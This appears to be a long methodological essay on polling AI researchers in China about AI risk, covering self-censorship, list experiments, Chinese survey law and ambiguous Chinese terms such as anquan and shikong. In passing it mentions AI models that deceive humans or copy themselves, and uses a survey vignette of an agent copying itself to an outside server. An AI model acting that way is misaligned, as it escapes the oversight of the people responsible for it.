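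Weighting counts the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. Suppose a survey gets 270 answers from academics in China and 30 from company engineers, but the two groups are actually the same size. Counting each group as half would correct the balance, but 30 engineers would determine half the result. The margin of error would rise from 6 points to about 9, as large as that of a random sample of about 110 people. Nobody has reliable figures for how many AI researchers in China work in companies, so the team would also have to guess the weights. As Dominitz and Manski point out, weighting works only if respondents in each category resemble the non-respondents in it, and when nothing is known about the non-respondents, it can make the bias worse.

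Grace suggests a more direct approach: paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. A team could choose 500 non-respondents in China at random and offer each $200. If half accepted, the team would spend $50,000 and learn something about people who normally ignore surveys. If 15 percent had answered the original survey, the share of people the team knew nothing about would fall from 85 percent to about 43 percent. The range of possible results would still be wide, and the half who refused $200 might have the strongest reasons not to answer.

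## Political sensitivity and what respondents will say

Researchers who agree to take part in a survey may still censor themselves, either by giving a safer answer than the one they believe or by leaving a question blank. According to *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), people change their answers only if they have in mind a person or organisation that might care, think it could find out what they said, know which answer it would prefer, and expect a different answer to have consequences such as embarrassment, loss of money or prison.

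An engineer at Alibaba answering a survey might be thinking of the government, a manager, or the foreign professor who sent it, and each may prefer a different answer. On some questions the employer matters most. For example, saying that the company's safety tests are inadequate carries little political danger but could keep the engineer from being promoted.

### Which AI questions are sensitive

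Research on censorship suggests which kinds of criticism are politically dangerous. *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao 2018) reports an experiment with Chinese media professionals, who regularly receive guidelines from the censors. Criticism that challenged the Communist Party's rule made censorship stricter. Criticism of the government's performance had no effect alone, but made censorship stricter still when combined with a strong political challenge. An engineer can therefore probably complain that an AI regulation is slow or badly drafted, but not that it exists to protect the Party. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment studied what the media will publish, not what people tell pollsters.

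The safer answers in this table are inferred from Shao's result and from official statements, not from a survey.

| Question | Why it is sensitive | Safer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI surveillance threaten privacy? | The state runs much of the surveillance | Yes, because of companies and criminals |
| Could rulers use AI to entrench their power? | It concerns the Party's rule directly | Yes, in other countries |
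| Should China limit its military use of AI? | It touches on secrecy and patriotism | Humans should stay in control |
| Are China's AI rules badly designed? | It criticises the government, though mostly its performance | They are sound but could improve |
| Should AI companies slow down, as American executives propose? | The foreign ministry has rejected the proposal | No |
| Could people lose control of AI? | The top leader has raised the danger himself | Yes |

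Surveys can sometimes cover sensitive subjects. The students ranked surveillance as the top AI risk even though the poll recorded their WeChat IDs. Some of them, however, may have been thinking of surveillance by app companies rather than the police.

### The official line in 2026

The last two rows of the table reflect statements that the Chinese government made within about two months of each other. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, his speech at the Shanghai conference on 17 July, Xi (2026) called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control" and said that AI must always remain under human control. He also objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

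Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist who commented on the speech for DigiChina, believes it was Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. Xi had used the phrase in January about future technologies in general. She is not sure that China's leaders share the international safety community's fear of systems that pursue the wrong goals, because when officials talk about "control" they can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Even so, a researcher who tells a pollster that loss of control is a serious danger is now repeating something Xi has said publicly.

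The foreign ministry's reply to Amodei in September made a different worry awkward to express. The ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Amodei had also written that he wanted to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible, so a Chinese engineer who endorsed his proposal could appear to endorse that aim too.

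The government rejected Amodei's remedy but did not deny the danger. The same article reports that China published a third edition of its AI safety governance framework that month, covering autonomous agents, self-improving AI and cyber threats from the most advanced models. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted in the article, thinks Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people assume.

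Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more concerned with threats to the Party. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) summarises an essay he published in September, which listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. Chen warned that hostile forces could use synthetic audio, video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing AI development.

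SCSP, an American think tank concerned with technological competition with China, concludes that Americans debate safety versus speed, while the main tension in China is between control and speed. It also thinks that Chinese developers worry less about dangerous future capabilities than about breaking current rules, especially those on politically sensitive content.

Chen's essay makes it harder to interpret Chinese researchers' survey answers about misinformation. Misinformation ranks near the top of researchers' worries in both the AI Impacts and UCL surveys, whose respondents mostly work outside China. An engineer in Beijing who gives the same answer may share their foreign colleagues' worry, or may have picked misinformation because the security minister put it first.

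### Pressure in both directions

Political pressure can make researchers sound more worried than they are as well as less. Let *p* be the share who are truly worried, *h* the share of the worried who hide it, and *e* the share of the unworried who claim to be worried. Then

reported worry = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

Suppose that 40 percent of researchers are worried. If the question is tied to the American proposal, a quarter of the worried might hide it and nobody would exaggerate, so the poll would show 30 percent. If the question repeats Xi's phrase about loss of control, the worried would have no reason to hide it, but a quarter of the unworried might agree out of caution. The poll would then show 55 percent, although the researchers' opinions are the same in both cases.

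The two kinds of pressure can also cancel out. If 120 of 300 respondents were worried, but 30 of them hid it and 30 of the others pretended to be worried, the poll would report the correct 40 percent even though one respondent in five had answered untruthfully. A comparison of professors with engineers could still be badly wrong if most of those hiding their worry were engineers and most of those pretending were professors.

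National pride could also push people towards optimism. Someone who works for a company that the government and the press celebrate may feel that doubting AI is disloyal. Pride might also explain some of the Chinese public's confidence that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but nobody has measured how much.

A pollster could measure part of this pressure by attributing the same proposal to different people. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would read that "some scientists" want the most advanced AI to develop more slowly, and the other half would read that the heads of American AI companies want this. The gap in support would show how much the American association matters, though with a few hundred respondents only a large gap would be distinguishable from chance.

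### How a list experiment works

Political scientists have tried to measure self-censorship in China with list experiments, which estimate how common a sensitive view is without any respondent revealing their own answer. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people online between April and June 2018. Their test of trust in the central government worked like this:

1. They assigned respondents to groups at random, so that the groups should have similar opinions on average.
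2. One group saw four items meant to be harmless: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. Each person reported how many of the four they trusted, but not which ones.
3. Another group saw the same four items plus the central government, and also reported only a number.
4. The researchers subtracted the first group's average from the second's. If the averages were 2.00 and 2.77, for example, about 77 percent of people would trust the central government.

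Trust in the police is an odd choice of harmless item in China, but both groups had the same reason to exaggerate it, so the exaggeration should roughly cancel out when the groups are compared.

The list does not protect someone who agrees with everything on it. Blair and colleagues reproduce the results of a Kenyan survey on vote buying. One of its lists contained four ordinary campaign experiences and a fifth item, receiving money from a party or politician. Twelve people answered "five" and so admitted to taking the money. Designers try to avoid this by choosing harmless items so that few people will agree with all of them.

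The method also depends on respondents counting carefully and believing that the count hides their opinion. Some interviewers in China have seen people count the items on their fingers, revealing which ones they agree with.

### What list experiments have found in China

Estimates of how much Chinese respondents overstate their support for the government range from a few percentage points to nearly thirty. Nicholson and Huang compare their results with those of Wenfang Tang, who included a list experiment in a nationally representative face-to-face survey. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) used an online survey with four list experiments on common measures of support for the regime.

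| Study | Subject | Asked directly | List estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenfang Tang, 2012–13 | Trust in the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trust in the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Ending the presidential term limit | 59.6% | about 37% | 22.6 |
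| Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018 | Four measures of regime support | | | 16 to 22 |

The figures for Robinson and Tannenberg come from their working paper. Nicholson and Huang cite a 25-point gap from the version published in 2019, and another team's online experiment found a gap of 28 points.

Two later online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020, produced similarly large gaps. In June, about 94 percent of respondents said they supported Xi's leadership when asked directly, but the list estimate was between 65 and 70 percent. About 8 percent said directly that fear kept them from protesting, compared with almost 40 percent in the list estimate. The list estimates of support may still be too high, because respondents could have suspected that the authorities were monitoring the survey. About half of respondents also failed a check on whether they were counting the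 items properly, but excluding them did not substantially change the results.

The studies disagree about whether direct polls in China are roughly right or badly wrong. Tang's small gap may mean that people were candid, or that having an interviewer present made the list experiment fail. The online samples in the 2018 studies were younger and better educated than the population. Nicholson and Huang weighted theirs to match Chinese internet users, and they suspect that the unweighted results of the other online studies exaggerate how much people hold back. They still found that a majority trusted the central government, so even though people hold back, their real opinion need not be the opposite of the one they report.

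Chinese respondents are not unusual among people living under authoritarian governments. Blair and colleagues combined 30 years of list experiments and found that bias was usually below 10 percentage points. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a later list of corrections to their paper, gives an average overstatement of 14.2 points across 21 studies of support for authoritarian regimes. They estimate that another such study would have about an even chance of finding a bias between 4.5 and 23.9 points.

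None of these experiments asked about AI, and AI researchers could be more or less candid about it than the public is about its leaders. Most AI questions don't ask for a verdict on the leadership, which suggests a bias closer to the 5 points for local government. A question about the American slowdown proposal in late 2026 might be more like Nicholson and Huang's question about the presidential term limit, asked soon after the government abolished it, because in both cases everyone would know which answer the leadership preferred.

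The term-limit question also had a neutral option. Judging by their list answers, only 44.2 percent of the people who chose it seemed to support the change, so most may have quietly opposed it. A "not sure" in an AI poll could hide an opinion in the same way. In the 2023 poll on the pause letter, people who privately wanted a pause could have chosen "would not be effective", though the government had no well-known position on the letter at the time.

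### Too few experts for a list experiment

A list experiment protects respondents by adding noise to their answers, so it needs many more people than a direct question. Suppose that each of the four harmless items splits respondents evenly, and that agreeing with one says nothing about the others. Each item adds 0.25 to the variance of the counts, a measure of how spread out they are. The variance is then 1 in the group with four items and 1.25 in the group with five, if the sensitive item also splits people evenly. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error is

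1.96 × √(1/500 + 1.25/500) ≈ 0.13

or about 13 percentage points. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about 3 points.

Using the average spread in past studies, Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. Lists with well-chosen items need somewhat fewer. The next table applies Blair and colleagues' formula to smaller samples, for an evenly split opinion. The sample of 300 is roughly the number of UCL respondents who worked in China, and the sample of 70 is the likely number of large-model practitioners in the 2023 poll. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists and sees the sensitive item in one of them, which cuts the variance by about half.

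| Method | 1,000 people | 300 people | 70 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 3 points | 6 points | 12 points |
| List experiment | 11 points | 21 points | 43 points |
| Double list experiment | 8 points | 15 points | 31 points |

If half of 300 researchers in China held a sensitive view, a single list experiment might give an estimate anywhere from 29 to 71 percent. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 5,150 responses, nearly the estimated number of authors from Chinese institutions on the whole AI Impacts list.

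A list experiment can remove the bias in answers to a direct question, but its estimate is noisier, so the direct question can still come closer to the truth. According to the corrections to Blair and colleagues' paper, with 1,000 people a direct question must be off by more than 5.6 points for a list experiment to be the better choice. The same calculation gives about 10 points for 300 people and 21 for 70. If researchers shade their answers about AI by 5 points, a direct question would be better at any of these sizes. If they shade them by 20, a list experiment with 300 people would usually come closer, but it would still be too imprecise to compare engineers with professors or China with the United States.

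### Other ways to get candid answers

People who open a survey through a public link, without logging in or collecting a payment, have less reason to think that anyone could trace their answers. But there are so few AI researchers that a questionnaire can identify them even without their names. Any one Chinese start-up, for example, is unlikely to have more than a handful of women who train models and finished a doctorate in 2021. A team that wants candid answers should ask for few personal details, but it will then be unable to separate the groups it most wants to compare.

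Surveys can also ask about other people, for example "What share of your colleagues think AI could escape human control?" Respondents can give a high figure without revealing their own view, but they may not know what their colleagues think. The safety professor who told Labenz that colleagues never compared their estimates of the risk of catastrophe over lunch could only have guessed. If worried people mostly keep quiet, respondents will underestimate how many there are.

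A Chinese interviewer may put respondents at ease and will understand more of what they imply, but might also know their boss, which could make them more guarded. A foreign interviewer is less likely to know their boss but may make them feel obliged to defend China. Assigning interviewers at random could show whether the choice of interviewer affects their answers.

Skipped questions can be a sign of self-censorship. Because people also skip questions when they are tired or uninformed, analysts subtract the share who skip harmless political questions from the share who skip sensitive ones. By this measure, Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll, were among the most reticent in authoritarian countries in 2001, 2007 and 2012.

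Refusal rates are probably a poor measure of self-censorship among AI researchers. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, compared four earlier studies and found that educated, wealthier and urban Chinese people were less likely to refuse sensitive questions but more likely to give false answers. They also report mixed evidence on fear, and note that some people skip questions because they don't understand them. In Zeng and Sun's poll, 61 of the honours group answered the question about existential risk and 62 answered each of the others, so almost nobody avoided it, but the 61 may not all have been candid.

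Li and colleagues also found that self-censorship can create false patterns. When asked directly, people who benefited from social welfare appeared to trust local officials more, but in list-experiment data the link disappeared or reversed. An apparent gap between company engineers and academics on AI risk could be misleading in the same way if one group feels freer to speak.

Some psychologists avoid self-reports by timing how quickly people associate a term such as "government" with good or bad words. *In Government We Trust* reports that the wish to give an acceptable answer affected the trust people expressed in China's government but not the trust measured indirectly. A similar test could show whether an engineer has pleasant or unpleasant associations with "artificial intelligence", but not whether the engineer expects a catastrophe or supports a pause, because those are considered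 judgements.

### Rules on surveys run from abroad

Chinese law also limits what foreign teams can ask and how. The Measures for the Administration of Foreign-Related Investigation, issued by the National Bureau of Statistics in 2004, bar foreign organisations and individuals from conducting surveys directly in China. They must use a licensed institution, and a social survey, unlike market research, also needs approval from the national or a provincial statistics office. The Measures also cover surveys that foreigners fund or whose results go to foreigners, so working with a Chinese partner does not exempt a foreign team. In 2023 Beijing's statistics bureau imposed penalties of about 10.7 million yuan on Mintz Group, an American investigations company, for conducting foreign-related investigations without approval. The Measures predate surveys like those of AI Impacts and UCL, and it is unclear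 whether a questionnaire emailed from California counts as a survey conducted in China.

Government approval of a survey could itself make respondents more cautious. The first page of an approved questionnaire must show the licence number, the approving office and the approval number, and say that taking part is voluntary. By Blair and colleagues' reasoning, this is a poor way to begin a sensitive survey, because it reminds people of the government just before they answer.

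The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires separate consent before anyone sends a person's data out of China, and normally a security assessment, a certification or a standard contract as well. The law is less of an obstacle for small surveys, because rules the internet regulator issued in March 2024 exempt most organisations from those procedures if they export only non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people a year. The law also does not treat properly anonymised answers as personal information. A team that keeps email addresses next to opinions about the government would have a weaker case for relying on either provision.

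The Counter-Espionage Law is vaguer and could worry respondents more. A revision that took effect in July 2023 extended it beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", without defining those interests. Answering a question about the chance of human extinction seems unlikely to fall under the law. An engineer who told a foreign researcher that an unreleased model had broken out of its test environment would have more reason to worry, and might also be breaching a confidentiality agreement. Asking respondents what they believe is therefore safer than asking what they have seen at work, although what they have seen would be better evidence of the danger.

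Respondents may overestimate the risk of reprisals. At a conference in Michigan in June 2022, none of the eight specialists on a panel about survey methods in China had ever heard of anyone facing reprisals for answering a survey. But the panel took place a year before the Counter-Espionage Law changed, and fear of reprisals can affect people's answers even when reprisals are unlikely.

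## How risk terms change meaning in Chinese

Even candid answers can mislead a pollster if the Chinese question means something different from the English one. Corvino and Li, for example, translated most of their questions for students from American polls. Several key terms in such polls have no exact Chinese equivalent, and Chinese officials and engineers also use the nearest words for other things.

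### Safety and security (安全, *anquan*)

The word *anquan* appears twice in the Chinese title of a 2025 national standard for generative AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Its translators rendered the first *anquan* as "security", in "cybersecurity", and the second as "safety". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) calls the same standard "Basic Security Requirements".

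The standard covers 31 kinds of risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats academic research and public art as possible forms of extremism. Other risks on the list, such as discrimination, would be familiar to a Western company.

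Officials also use *anquan* for disasters. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues point out, China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Both meanings can occur in one document. In the 2024 requirements that Wasil and Durgin quote, the drafters warned about both content that incites subversion and models that can deceive humans or copy themselves.

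This affects one of the most quoted survey results, that 70 percent of AI Impacts respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Grace and colleagues defined this research as work aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems. An engineer in Hangzhou who maintains a bank of 2,000 test questions could reasonably think the definition covers that job.

Suppose half of the engineers in China and half of those in the United States want more research on catastrophic risks. If 30 percent of the other Chinese engineers also say yes in a poll because they want better content filtering, the poll will show 65 percent support in China and 50 percent in the United States. Support for research on catastrophic risks would still be the same in both countries.

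The same doubt applies to company pledges. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed commitments on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw as a surprising consensus with foreign developers on preventing catastrophe. China Media Project replies that ten of the seventeen also contributed to the standard with the 31 risks, so they probably understood *anquan* in the Party's sense. The signatures don't show which sense a company meant, and it could have meant both.

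### Loss of control (失控, *shikong*)

In everyday Chinese, a skidding car, a rumour or house prices can all be *shikong*, or out of control. Writers on AI policy also apply the idea of losing control to different dangers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the second edition of China's AI safety framework, from September 2025. The framework warns of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists might obtain through AI, and of people losing control of AI systems themselves.

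The drafters proposed different remedies for the two dangers. They wanted developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, and they suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for systems that escape human control. An engineer who tells a pollster that companies should do more to prevent loss of control might therefore want them to filter their training data or to build an off switch.

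Some Chinese writers give human control a broader meaning. Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, thinks an essay in the Party's top theory journal points towards a definition that includes preserving human judgement and power. The journal published the essay a day before Xi's July 2026 speech about loss of control. Under that definition, people who let chatbots do their thinking have lost some control even if the chatbots obey them.

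SCSP also asks which humans should have the control that officials call for. A chatbot that criticises the Party when a user asks it to is under the user's control but not the Party's. A Chinese regulator and an American safety researcher might both call for more control of AI but disagree about whether that chatbot is a problem.

### General and strong AI

*Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but *tongyong* also means "general-purpose". A translator at CSET chose "general purpose AI" for one document, reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean AI with broad abilities rather than AI that thinks like a human.

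Two of the centre's own analysts, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, disagree. They told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese term. They added that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI.

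Both sides may be right, because some Chinese writers use "AGI" itself loosely. In January 2025 the Chinese army's newspaper published an article on AGI and war, translated in *PLA Daily Translation*. Its two military writers spelled out the Chinese term once and then used the English abbreviation, which the translator takes as a sign that they meant the transformative kind of AI. The newspaper's introduction describes AGI as human-level intelligence. But the article also calls large language models, which were already on sale, "a representative form of AGI".

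Official definitions are no stricter. In April 2023 China's top leaders called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* quotes a state newspaper's explanation of the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", a definition that does not require AI to match humans. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which could equally mean AGI or better general-purpose products. An online post about that line had the headline *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*.

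A poll that asks "When will AGI arrive?" could therefore produce a very early date because many respondents take "AGI" to mean general-purpose products. Suppose those respondents answer "in 2 years", while people who think of human-level machines answer "in 20 years". If the share thinking of products rises from 45 to 55 percent, the median falls from 20 years to 2, although nobody's expectations about the technology have changed.

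This confusion probably doesn't explain why Chinese-educated researchers gave earlier dates than American-educated ones in the AI Impacts surveys. The surveys asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI, and the definition of HLMI excludes today's products.

"Strong AI" (强人工智能, *qiang rengong zhineng*), the term in Zeng and Sun's poll, belongs to a different scale from "general-purpose AI". An editor's comment on the army newspaper's article describes AI as moving from weak to strong and also from specialised to general-purpose, so a chatbot could be general-purpose and still weak. Since John Searle's work in 1980, many Western philosophers have used "strong AI" to mean a machine that really has a mind. A respondent who knows that usage could deny that strong AI will ever exist and still expect machines to take over every job.

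### Existential risk and alignment

To find Chinese statements about existential risk, Wasil and Durgin searched for 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*), literally "survival risk". *Shengcun* is also an everyday word for making a living or staying in business, so a start-up running out of money has a *shengcun* problem. A pollster who uses the phrase should specify that it refers to the survival of humanity.

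Some writers prefer 存在风险 (*cunzai fengxian*), literally "existence risk". But *cunzai* is also the ordinary verb "to exist", so a Chinese reader would normally take 人工智能存在风险 to mean "AI carries risks", which almost anyone could agree with. Writing 存在性风险 (*cunzaixing fengxian*) turns the first word into an adjective and removes the ambiguity, though it sounds philosophical. "Extinction risk" (灭绝风险, *miejue fengxian*) is clear, but it leaves out a future in which people survive without any power over their lives. A limited search found no study of how Chinese engineers understand these alternatives.

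Experts also differ over which dangers count as existential risks. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, whose commentary on the 2025 framework gives the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction as an example. Many Western researchers would call most attacks with such weapons catastrophic rather than existential.

The usual word for alignment is 对齐 (*duiqi*), which also means lining up text on a page. In Chinese technology companies, it is office slang for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. Heide reports that Beijing's city government used a more precise phrase in 2023, when it called for more research on 人类意图对齐, or alignment with human intentions.

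Even among engineers who know the technical meaning of "alignment", answers to questions about it depend on what their company aligns its models with. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold core socialist values. When China Media Project asked a Zhipu model about Taiwan's democratisation, the model replied that there was no such process. An engineer could count that as successful alignment, since the developer was supposed to make the model answer that way. English has a similar ambiguity, because American companies also use "alignment" for training models to follow their content rules.

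### Measurement equivalence

Survey researchers say that a question has measurement equivalence when it means the same to two groups, so that their answers can be compared. A simple model shows what can go wrong:

answer = *a* + *b* × opinion

Here *opinion* is how worried a person really is, *b* is how strongly the answer changes with that worry, and *a* is a constant that the wording adds to the answer of everyone in the group. Suppose that engineers in both countries have an average worry of 5 out of 10, and that *b* is 1 in both. If *a* is 0 in English and 1.5 in Chinese, because *anquan* also brings censorship to mind, the average answer will be 5 in English and 6.5 in Chinese.

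A pollster can compare averages between countries only if both *a* and *b* match. If *b* matches but *a* doesn't, comparisons within each country are still valid. The Chinese poll could show that professors are more worried than engineers, because the extra 1.5 points would cancel out, but not that Chinese engineers are more worried than American ones. Even the comparison within China would fail if professors and engineers understood *anquan* differently.

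Tahaei and colleagues cite two British surveys that put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1 percent and 6 percent, but did not disagree in this way about the white majority. Wording is only one possible cause, but a survey that works well for the majority may work badly for other groups. They also found that the ethical concepts in public surveys on AI are prone to Western assumptions.

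### Testing a translation

Back-translation is the cheapest check. One translator puts the question into Chinese, another translates it back into English without seeing the original, and the team compares the two English versions. This catches plain mistakes, but it can miss the ambiguities above. The second translator will probably turn *anquan* back into "safety", and the English versions will match even though Chinese readers were also thinking of security. Using several translators helps because one might write "security", as DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's AI white paper does, and the team would notice the disagreement.

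Cognitive interviews test what readers understand. An interviewer asks an engineer to answer the question, explain the answer and say what came to mind at the word *anquan*. The numbers needed are small. If one engineer in five misreads a question, the chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen engineers will do so is

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.96

or 96 percent. Grace and colleagues tested their new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, and a team could do the same in Chinese.

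Anchoring vignettes help adjust for people using the same scale differently. Everyone rates the same described case and also answers the main question. For example, a survey might describe an AI agent that copies itself to an outside server, where engineers find and delete the copy within a day. Respondents would rate from 0 to 10 how serious this loss of control was, then rate the danger of losing control of advanced AI over the next ten years.

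Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou rates the described incident 4 and the future danger 6, while one in San Francisco rates them 8 and 6. Both give the future danger the same rating, but only the Hangzhou engineer considers it worse than the incident. The method assumes that both understood the incident in the same way and that each used the scale consistently.

Political scientists applied it in the early 2000s to surveys in which people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although only Mexico held competitive national elections. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the described cases, Mexico ranked higher.

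Split-sample tests, which give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, show how much wording matters. In the 2023 test by Grace and colleagues, respondents asked for a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for a probability put it 34 years away. If a Chinese poll asked for a year and an American poll asked for a probability, researchers in China would appear to expect HLMI twice as soon even if the two groups agreed.

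Wording had less effect on the extinction questions. According to Grace and colleagues, adding "within the next 100 years" to one of them reduced the share of respondents who put the chance at 10 percent or more from 47 to 41 percent. That 6-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 5 points.

For the question about safety research, the team showed half the respondents an extra example about biased AI, and the answers hardly changed. A Chinese survey could use the same design with content filtering as the extra example. If support rose, some respondents would be counting censorship as safety work only when reminded of it. If support stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because respondents might already count censorship without the reminder.

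### Translating an extinction question

One version of the AI Impacts extinction question asks for the probability that, within the next 100 years, future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The two Chinese versions below are illustrative, and nobody has tested them. A literal translation might be:

> 您认为未来人工智能的进步在未来100年内导致人类灭绝，或导致人类物种遭受类似的永久且严重的权力剥夺的概率是多少？

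An improved version might be:

> 未来100年内，人工智能（包括尚未出现的系统）导致以下任一结果的概率有多大？
>
> （1）全人类灭绝；
>
> （2）人类虽然存续，但永久失去决定自身未来的能力。
>
> 无论是人工智能自行造成的，还是有人利用人工智能造成的，都请计算在内。请填写0到100之间的数字（可以是小数）：____%

In English, the improved version reads: "Within the next 100 years, how likely is AI (including systems that do not exist yet) to lead to either of these outcomes? (1) All humans die out. (2) Humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future. Count both harm that AI causes by itself and harm that people cause by using AI. Enter a number from 0 to 100 (decimals allowed)."

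| Part of the question | Literal version | Improved version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI advances" | 人工智能的进步 | 人工智能 | *Jinbu* (进步) means change for the better, so progress that causes extinction sounds contradictory |
| "Disempowerment" | 权力剥夺 | 永久失去决定自身未来的能力 | The literal phrase resembles 剥夺政治权利, "deprivation of political rights", a penalty in Chinese criminal law |
| The two outcomes | One long clause | A numbered list | Readers may not see what "similarly" refers to |
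| Who causes the harm | Not stated | AI by itself or people using it | Some engineers may think only of rogue machines and others only of terrorists |
| Form of the answer | Not stated | A number, with decimals allowed | Respondents who think the chance is below 1 percent can say so |

Neither version uses *anquan*, *shikong* or *shengcun fengxian*. All three terms have other common meanings, and the first two also have official ones. The improved version invites respondents to use decimals but gives no example of a rare event. In the experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave much lower estimates of the risk from AI after seeing the odds of unlikely events.

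The extra explanations change the question, so a team comparing countries would have to add them to the English version too. The team would also lose the direct comparison with earlier AI Impacts results unless some respondents still received the old wording.

A team could then randomly assign bilingual researchers in China to the new English version, its Chinese equivalent or the literal translation. With 100 people per version, the margin of error for the difference between two versions would be about 14 percentage points on an evenly split question. In the AI Impacts survey, changing the wording of the extinction question moved the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10 percent by no more than 10 points, so a test of this size could miss an effect that large. Interviews would have to find most of the problems before the survey went out.
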